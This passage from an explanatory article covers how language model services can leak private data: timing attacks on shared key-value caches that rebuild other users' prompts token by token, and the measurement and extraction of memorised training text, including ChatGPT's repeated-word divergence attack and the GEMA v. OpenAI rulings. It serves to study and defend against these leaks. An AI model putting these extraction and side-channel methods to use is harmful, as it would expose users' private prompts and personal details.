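If a stranger's file really was in the context, manipulating the model could have helped expose it. An attacker could keep asking ChatGPT to output everything in its context, hoping that a fault would eventually put someone else's text there. A successful jailbreak would help if the model refused. But the attacker couldn't control when the fault happened or whose file it exposed. If one request in 100,000 were faulty, reaching one would take 100,000 requests on average, and a service that monitors for unusual activity might notice them.

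Uzonyi recommends that companies send any report that a model revealed another person's data to someone who can search the internal records before closing the report. The recommendation is sound, although the argument for it relies partly on the doubtful idea that a model would rarely make up specific and consistent details.

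## Caches shared between users

A cache mix-up is one unconfirmed explanation of the medical file that Uzonyi saw in ChatGPT. But a shared cache can also leak data when it works as intended. An attacker sends ordinary requests, measures how quickly the replies begin, and uses the timing to work out what someone else has typed. This is a borderline case, because the attacker learns the other person's prompt without the model ever outputting it.

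### Why a familiar beginning is faster

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of an answer. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which tokens matter, and takes information from their values. The server keeps the keys and values in the **key-value cache** so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token of the answer.

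A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical, whoever sent the prompts. The server can reuse them and start computing at the first token that differs. The time until the answer begins is roughly

T ≈ t₀ + c(n − h)

where n is the length of the prompt, h is the number of tokens at its start that match a cached prompt, c is the time needed to process one token, and t₀ covers everything else, such as the network.

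Reusing cached input saves providers a lot of computing, and they pass some of the saving on to customers. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026.

### How a fast reply confirms a guess

Suppose all users of a service share one cache, t₀ is 100 milliseconds, and each new word takes 10 milliseconds. Anna has just asked, "My doctor says I have epilepsy. Can I still drive?" Ben tries three prompts of six words each.

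| Ben's prompt | Words that match Anna's from the start | Time until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Please recommend a good Italian restaurant | 0 | 160 ms |
| My doctor says I have asthma | 5 | 110 ms |
| My doctor says I have epilepsy | 6 | 100 ms |

From the third reply, Ben learns that somebody recently sent a prompt with this beginning. He doesn't learn that it was Anna, unless he has other reasons to think so. Her prompt changed only the arrival time of his answer, not its content, but that is enough to break the isolation between users. Security researchers call this kind of leak a timing side channel.

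Ben doesn't have to guess a whole sentence at once. Imagine ten unknown words with 1,000 plausible candidates for each. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible combinations. But a correct first word already makes the reply slightly faster, so Ben can find it, keep it and move on to the second. He then needs at most

10 × 1,000 = 10,000

guesses. A combination lock that clicked at each correct digit would have the same weakness.

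If the server reuses only whole blocks of b words, the maximum rises to (10/b) × 1,000ᵇ, which is five million for blocks of two. Real attackers do better because they can use a language model to suggest likely phrases. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an attack recovered 91.5% of tokens when a single extra token could match, and 49.0% when at least four had to match together. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, works in blocks of 16 tokens, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026).

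Commercial services also cache only long prompts, and in January 2026 the minimum was 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and Anthropic. This protects users less than it seems to, because a short secret often follows a long standard text. *KeyPooling* (2026) points out that publicly available agent software puts its instructions and tool descriptions before the user's private request, so an attacker can copy them.

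### PromptPeek and OptiLeak

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed other users' prompts with an attack called PromptPeek. They ran Llama2-13B, an open model, on a single graphics processor with SGLang, another popular program for serving models. The attacker used a separate model to suggest likely next tokens, then identified correct guesses by the order of the replies rather than their exact speed. By default, SGLang moved requests with the longest cached beginning to the front of the queue, so it answered a correct guess before the wrong ones.

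| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template, but not what the user had filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input, but not the template around it | 98% | 91% |
| Neither | 95% | 81% |

The attack needed far fewer requests when the attacker knew the template. One template, a request for a health plan, had blanks for gender, age, weight and height, and the attacker could fill in all four with 60 requests. In another prompt, recovering the token "Frank", from "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with some.

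These recovery rates come from favourable conditions, with only one victim using the server. In a separate test, the attack recovered less of each prompt once there were more than about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second, because their requests filled the memory and pushed the victim's text out. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud service, where the attacker's request might go to a different processor from the one holding the victim's text.

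The number of guesses an attacker needs depends heavily on how well they know the subject. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*OptiLeak*, 2026) trained the guessing model on texts from the victim's field, and then specifically on words it predicted poorly, such as "skin" in a note about a patient's rash. On a set of questions about company finances, the average number of requests per token fell from 240.81 to 19.29, and the share of prompts recovered within 1,000 requests rose from 2% to 90%. On questions about medical research, that share rose only from 3% to 31%.

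An attacker's model trained on the wrong field, finance, needed 54% more requests for the medical research questions than one without special training. Wang and colleagues also used SGLang and assumed that attacker and victim shared a cache. Their results show that a shared cache can be more dangerous than earlier estimates suggested, but don't show how many services have one.

### An audit of commercial providers

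In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to find out which ones shared caches between customers. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another and compared the reply times with those for completely new prompts. Nobody else would have sent the same letters, so consistently faster replies to the matching prompts meant that the two accounts shared a cache.

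Tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between customers. Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate did so for a chat model, and OpenAI and Microsoft Azure for an embedding model. The two other chat models with caching, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

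The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the audit came out.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts, but couldn't do it in practice because they couldn't reliably detect whether one more token was in the cache. When Sun and Xiao measured an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds, or roughly 0.07 milliseconds per token. Internet delays normally vary by much more than that. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first guess puts the guessed text into the cache.

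Better methods have since made this less reassuring. Sun and Xiao could detect a match of only 16 tokens on an idle server by timing a group of requests together. However, they tested whether a known text was in the cache and didn't reconstruct unknown prompts.

### Separate caches for each customer

The most direct defence is to stop one customer's request from using another's cached results. A server usually finds a cached block by a label computed from its tokens and the label of the block before it. vLLM lets the operator add a value specific to each customer, called a salt:

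K₁ = H(salt, block₁), K₂ = H(K₁, block₂), and so on

Here H is a function that gives each distinct input a practically unique label. If Anna and Ben have different salts, the same prompt produces different labels, so Ben's request never retrieves Anna's results.

Separate caches make the service slower because the server has to process the same text again for each customer. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token took 2.3% to 8.9% longer with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one. In tests with long conversations, the delay grew by 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1.

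Gu and colleagues expected a smaller loss because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. How often they do probably depends on the service. Chu and colleagues found that the rate of reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% across three public collections of prompts.

Major providers now seem to accept this drawback. Sun and Xiao report that commercial services limit each cache to an organisation, a workspace or an account. Fireworks, one of the seven providers that had shared caches in 2024, gives timing attacks as the reason. DeepSeek promises in its documentation to separate caches by user, and the 2024 audit confirmed that it did. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no cache sharing between accounts in tests that connected directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks.

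A cache shared across an organisation still lets colleagues test guesses about each other's prompts. This could matter if, for example, managers use the same service to plan redundancies. Gu and colleagues suggest setting up separate organisations for groups of employees who shouldn't see each other's information.

Intermediaries can remove this separation. *CacheProbe* found cache sharing between OpenRouter customers at all three providers when requests went through OpenRouter's default mode. *KeyPooling* explains that when an intermediary uses one account for many customers, they look like a single customer to the provider. At OpenAI, 4.8% of the requests from a second OpenRouter account returned a usage record showing that most of the prompt was already in the cache. An attacker who receives such a record doesn't need to measure response times.

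### Sharing only harmless text

Selective sharing separates only sensitive text, to keep most of the speed of a shared cache. SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built, first treats all new text as private. It then checks the text in the background and shares it between customers only if it seems harmless. If the pattern of requests later looks like an attack, SafeKV makes the text private again.

In the tests with long conversations, SafeKV cut the extra delay from 50% to 12% for Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. It also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as separate caches did. On average, it stopped attacks in more than 94% of the test periods. In the rest, an attacker could still tell whether sensitive text was in the cache, so a hospital might well prefer separate caches, even though they are slower.

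Much of the team behind PromptPeek later designed CachePrune, a defence that makes the same distinction for individual tokens (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It reduced the time to the first token by a factor of up to 4.5, from 1,554 to 342 milliseconds. But the researchers compared it with a server that reused nothing between requests, so the result doesn't show how much faster CachePrune is than separate caches. They also sent a nearly identical prompt just before each test, which made reuse easy.

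CachePrune marks sensitive tokens and the server never shares them, so the simulated attacker recovered none of them from the shared cache. The attacker correctly inferred 2.2% of them from the surrounding text. A name or diagnosis is protected only if the detector marks it, and leakage rose when the researchers simulated missed tokens.

Even a perfect detector would leave a problem, because harmless text can reveal something private about the person who used it. For example, Anna might not want anyone to know that her assistant has just retrieved an encyclopaedia article on epilepsy. Sun and Xiao tested this with a system that searched 48 Wikipedia articles, assuming that the attacker knew when the victim asked a question. The attacker had to pick which of four passages the victim's search had ranked first, and was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% on a server at half capacity,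 compared with 25% for guessing.

### Why delaying fast replies is not enough

A provider could also share the whole cache between users and delay the fast replies so that they take as long as the slow ones. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing. Sun and Xiao found that the saving shows in the timing of other requests. If the server skips work on one request, it finishes the requests waiting behind it sooner, and some of those can belong to the attacker.

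They measured the attacker's success as

P(answers "cached" | cached) − P(answers "cached" | not cached)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On one server with realistic traffic, at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. To bring the score down to 0.1 on an idle server, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the length of the match and the attacker's method.

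Sun and Xiao also proved that this conflict is unavoidable for customers who stay within normal rate limits. Suppose that no attacker can score more than ε and that waiting times range from zero to R. Then the average time a customer saves on a text because k other accounts have sent it is at most

R × k × ε

With R = 2 seconds, k = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 20 milliseconds. If no leakage is allowed, customers gain nothing from each other's prompts, and only the provider benefits. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other.

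Refusal training can't fix any of this. The model should answer Ben's question about epilepsy, and he doesn't need to read the reply. Even if the model refused, the first word of the refusal would arrive sooner when the prompt was in the cache, so a model that refused every request would leak just as much. For the same reason, a jailbreak would give Ben no advantage.

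## What it means for a model to have memorised a text

A provider can give each customer a separate cache, but every customer's answers come from the same weights. If those weights contain one person's text, no login or permission check separates it from the model's other users. But most training text leaves only general patterns in the weights, and researchers have ways to measure which passages a model has kept word for word.

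**Memorisation** is the encoding of a specific training text in a model's weights. **Extraction** is getting the model to output that text word for word, or nearly so. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Only memorised text can be extracted, but a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

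### What does not count as memorisation

There is good evidence that a model has memorised a text only if it continues the text in the original words for longer than anyone could guess. For example, a developer might train a model on a public forum post in which Anna described her first epileptic seizure. If the model later tells a user that people often have to stop driving after a seizure, it could have learned that from thousands of other pages. If it writes a similar story in different words, that is at most a paraphrase. If it completes "Thank you for" with "reading", as Anna did, so would any model that has learned English. And if a user pastes in her post and asks for a copy, the model can take the words from its context.

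This definition is narrower than Anna's interest in privacy. If a model's output reveals in different words that she has epilepsy, her privacy is still breached, but a test for memorised text would not count it. Most of the research measures exact or nearly exact copies because software can check them against the original.

### The standard test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave a definition that much later work has built on. A text s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a passage p of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

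In the usual version of the test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text. They give the model the first 50, called the prefix, and compare its continuation with the next 50, called the suffix. Cooper equates 50 tokens with roughly 37 words. The probability that the model produces the suffix s₁ to s₅₀ after the prefix p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | p, s₁, …, s₄₉)

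Because this multiplies 50 numbers below 1, the result is tiny unless the model is almost sure of nearly every token.

| Typical probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries for one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

Repeated tries raise the chance of an exact copy, as they did against the clinic's instruction. If p is the probability of the whole suffix, the chance of at least one exact copy in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is again about 63% for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. A researcher who has the text can calculate p without making the thousand tries, by running the model once over the full 100 tokens and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the suffix. An attacker who lacks the original would first need to obtain the first half of the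 text, and a thousand tries would then produce a thousand different continuations with nothing to show which one is genuine.

Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, so each passage either passes or fails. This can miss text that the model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix, but its greedy continuation differed slightly and would have counted as a failure. Three nearly identical continuations, including the exact one, had a combined probability of about 36%. Allowing for small differences also raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model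 whose training data is public.

### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A model can give a text a high probability without having memorised it, if the text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The method's success with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised that line.

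They run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have memorised. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. A researcher who tested only the training text would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single newer passage that the model reproduced was later found to be in its training data.

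The comparison also provides a threshold for individual passages. If N unseen passages have been scored, the researchers compute for each candidate

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small value means hardly any unseen text is as predictable as the candidate. If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high, the value is 1/5,001, or 0.02%. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, this method identified 2.64% of the training passages as memorised using 50-token suffixes, but only 1.06% using 10-token ones. Short suffixes produce more matches, but each match is weaker evidence because much unseen text matches too.

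Cooper makes the same objection to the headline percentages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper which reported that models given extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and used prompts containing detailed summaries of the text. "Two cups on the table" would count as a match, though anyone might write it. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and thinks it plausible that extra training could reveal a great deal of memorised text.

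Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, are more sceptical about treating extraction as evidence of memorisation. They point out that a model can answer a sum it has never seen. When they trained small models on enough deduplicated web text, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as unseen ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues respond that such work overlooks near-copies of training text among the supposedly unseen passages. The two positions are closer than they sound, because neither group would call it memorisation if a model did no better on its training text than on comparable new text. If the model does far better on a long training passage, generalisation is a poor explanation.

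### Memorised but out of reach

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different texts can reveal memorisation, even when those probabilities are far too low for an attacker to use. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired novels in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer novels by the same writers. For *The Hunger Games*, they used its 2025 prequel, after removing quotations from older works such as Poe's "The Raven". No remaining 50-token passage in the newer novels had a probability above its pair's threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They counted a passage from an older novel as memorised if its probability exceeded the threshold for that pair.

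By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker allowed 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of success, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. The researchers therefore propose calling a text *extractably* memorised only if someone could obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

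The reliability of each book's threshold depends on the comparison used to set it. A sequel may be harder to predict than the original for reasons unrelated to training, and the highest score in one newer novel does not guarantee an error rate. But this uncertainty matters most for passages near the threshold, which no attacker could extract by repeated sampling.

### What makes a model memorise more

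In 2022, Carlini and colleagues identified three factors using the GPT-Neo models, which had up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They deliberately tested many passages that appeared repeatedly in the training data, so their percentages don't apply to training text in general.

Researchers compared passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with each doubling of the number of copies. Removing duplicates from the training data therefore helps, but some passages with few copies could still be extracted. A model is much less likely to reproduce a private letter that occurs once than a poem that appears on hundreds of websites.

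A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To check whether the larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same test to GPT-2 models, which had different training data. One of these completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

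**Length of the prefix.** The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. A test with a short prefix can therefore miss memorised text, and an attacker may need to already have much of a document to extract the rest.

Later tests have largely confirmed that these factors matter, but also show that they don't determine the result for any one text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Newer Llama models typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices also matter. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% from similarly sized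 models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers don't know whether those two models were trained on the whole book.

In practice, a prefix usually reaches a model along with other text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested how extraction changes when retrieved documents come before the prefix, as they would in a chatbot with a document collection. They used 50,000 random web passages and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions. Passages that a model strongly predicted mostly remained extractable. The documents made some borderline passages harder to extract and a smaller number easier. Connecting a model to a company's own documents may therefore reduce such leaks somewhat, but the memorised text remains in the model's weights.

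### Room for some texts, but not for all

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by treating memorisation as compression. A text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to write down, because one only has to record where the text departs from the prediction. The number of bits is −log₂ P(text). If P₀ is the probability under a reference model that has learned the general patterns, and P₁ the higher probability under the model being tested, the memorised information is

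log₂ P₁ − log₂ P₀

For instance, if the reference model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 1/8, the passage takes 150 bits to encode. If the tested model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the passage takes less than one bit, so the tested model has memorised about 149 bits of it.

To find the maximum a model can memorise, they trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting it must come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences, and training on more sequences didn't increase that total. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

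This number depends on how researchers measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews earlier work and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for small models that had to memorise random labels. These figures may not hold for models thousands of times larger, which must use some of their capacity for grammar, facts and skills.

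Even so, the numbers allow a rough estimate. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each token of training text. If a token of ordinary prose takes about 3 bits to store, even for a model that predicts the language well, the model could hold less than 0.1% of its training text word for word. The lower estimate of 0.8 bits per parameter would make that share smaller.

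One book, however, takes up very little room. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 bits on the same assumption. A model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, so the novel would take up slightly more than a millionth of its capacity. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would take up about one part in 190,000. A developer can therefore be right that a model is far too small to contain all its training data, and the model may still contain a particular book from beginning to end.

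Most texts leave only faint traces in a model. Morris and colleagues estimate that, with modern amounts of training data, the standard test for whether a model has trained on a text does no better than guessing for an average text. If Anna's forum post appeared only once in the training data, the test probably couldn't tell whether the model had trained on it.

### Whole novels in Llama 3.1 70B

The best evidence that a model can memorise an entire book comes from a 2025 study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues. They tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. About half of the 200 were a random sample, and the rest included well-known titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The researchers tested a 50-token passage at every tenth character of each book. They counted a passage as extractable if the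 model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it given the text before it.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B. About 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was in passages that could be extracted from it, and it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Even at a much stricter threshold of 50%, where a copy would take two tries on average, 43% of the Harry Potter book was still extractable. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors suing Meta, was extractable from any of the models tested.

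An average would have hidden this. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but a model can have a rate that low and still hold whole novels in its weights. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

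Extracting separate passages requires supplying half the book, so the researchers also tried to obtain the whole Harry Potter text at once. They gave the model only the first few words, then fed its own output back to it and used software to search for the most likely long continuation. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where their program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, and the method would not reproduce most of the other books they tested.

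They did not need a jailbreak because they used the basic version of the model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse. Their results show that the text can be in the weights before anyone tries to get round a refusal. The results alone don't show how much a user could extract from a commercial chatbot, which has had further training and usually runs behind filters.

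### Do the weights "contain" the book?

Most of the patterns in a model's weights are general, but some are so specific that they reproduce a particular text. Nobody can open a file of weights and find a page of Harry Potter in it, but if a few opening words are enough to recover a novel, the rest of the information must come from the weights. AI companies facing copyright claims have argued that weights hold only statistical correlations, while some authors describe models as giant copying machines. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think both descriptions are too simple.

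A German court accepted this reasoning on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, explains that the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of copying, separate from the copies in the chatbot's answers. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court's observation that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

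OpenAI relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to copies made while assembling the training data, but not to the training itself. A memorised lyric stays in the model after the analysis ends. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

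The finding of fact is plausible, because popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, and large models tend to memorise text of that kind. It is harder to say whether information in weights is a "copy" in the legal sense, and lawyers disagree. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that courts have mistaken AI training for copying. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds some of the court's reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* expresses surprise that the judges did not refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union before deciding it.

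Shortly before, a British court had reached a different conclusion about another model. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the court rejected the picture agency Getty's claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, because its weights did not store protected works. Both decisions could be factually right, since one model may have memorised certain lyrics while another has not memorised certain photographs. They conflict more directly if the British decision means that weights, being statistics, can never contain a work. The evidence on Llama 3.1 70B counts strongly against that idea.

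The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music, in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, formats that discard some detail but still preserve the work. The comparison works well for a song that the model can reproduce but less well for the model as a whole, because an MP3 file encodes one recording, whereas the same weights also produce music that copies nobody.

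Neither German decision is final. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal was still undecided at the time of the Suno ruling, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

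## Getting memorised text out of deployed models

GEMA obtained its lyrics from ChatGPT with simple requests, but chatbots often refuse to recite a text or reply with something else. A jailbreak can help in those cases, because the text is already in the weights that produce every answer. If a user supplies the opening of a passage, the chance of getting the rest is roughly

P(copy) = P(model continues the passage) × P(copy | model continues the passage)

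A jailbreak raises the chance that the model will try to continue a passage, while the chance that the continuation is exact depends mostly on training. Suppose a model continues a certain passage in only one of 1,000 attempts, but has memorised it so well that half of its continuations are exact. A jailbreak that makes it continue every time raises the chance of a copy from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2. If the model has never seen the passage, the chance of an exact continuation may be 10⁻¹⁵ or less, so the same jailbreak would still have almost no chance of producing a copy.

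### Why chat training hides text without erasing it

Developers first train a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and then train it to answer like an assistant and to refuse some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this second stage hinders extraction. The software puts the user's message into a template and the model starts a new reply after it, so the user can't just have the model carry on a sentence. The model may also decline to continue a text. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC's staff, it replied that they had not given it complete information, although it had memorised the passage.

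Chat training makes other replies more likely, but it needn't erase the memorised passage. The researchers found good evidence that the text remains. They gave random snippets of Wikipedia to two OpenAI models that were probably similar in size. In the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, 0.02% of tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from public web text. For the other model, which had no chat training, the figure was at least 0.85%. They also gave the chat model the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it by another method, each with the last 50 tokens removed. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, so this test alone would have missed nearly all of the memorised passages.

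Meta publishes both the base and the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the two can be compared more directly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version could reproduce up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book, which is too long a match to be chance. By the paper's measure, the share of the tested books that was reproduced fell from as much as 92% to between 10.5% and 24.5% after chat training, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further training on unrelated novels. These percentages are too high because the measure counts many short matches.

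### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that they could make GPT-3.5 Turbo stop behaving like a chatbot by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. After several hundred repetitions, the model sometimes started producing unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some of it came word for word from the training data. The researchers propose that the repetition makes the model fall back on what it learned in the first stage of training, which is to continue text from the internet.

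OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers needed another way to tell copied text from text the model had made up. They combined four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte dataset and indexed it so that a program could look up any passage quickly. They counted an output as a copy only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the dataset exactly. They had checked news articles written after the datasets were compiled and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, so they doubled that number to be safe.

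The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of requests. The true number was probably higher, because the nine-terabyte dataset they used to check the outputs covers only part of the web. Manual Google searches for 494 of the outputs found 150 online, but only 70 were in the dataset.

The attacker could not choose which text the model produced. The results included paragraphs from novels, Poe's "The Raven", computer code, lists of countries and the abstract of a paper in *Nature*. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service.

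The researchers checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers, email addresses, social media names or birthdays. Of the outputs that appeared to contain such details, 85.8% contained real ones. The researchers' summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, mentions a real email address and phone number that appeared in this way. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower figure of 9.5% but counts only phone numbers and email addresses.

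These details matched public datasets, so there is no reason to think they came from other users' conversations. However, the method can confirm a copy only if the original is public, so it can't show whether any of the unmatched text came from a private source.

On 30 August 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack, and they published it after 90 days. OpenAI has since blocked that attack, but models can still drift away from a repetitive task. This drift rarely produces much training text. GPT-4 did not leak in this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were copied from training text, and they came from 23 documents. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still drift and that GPT-5-mini kept repeating, but its researchers did not try to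 extract training text.

### Whole books from four commercial models

An attacker who wants a particular text needs a different method. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain 13 specific books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They had access only to the ordinary paid interfaces, with whatever protections the companies had in place.

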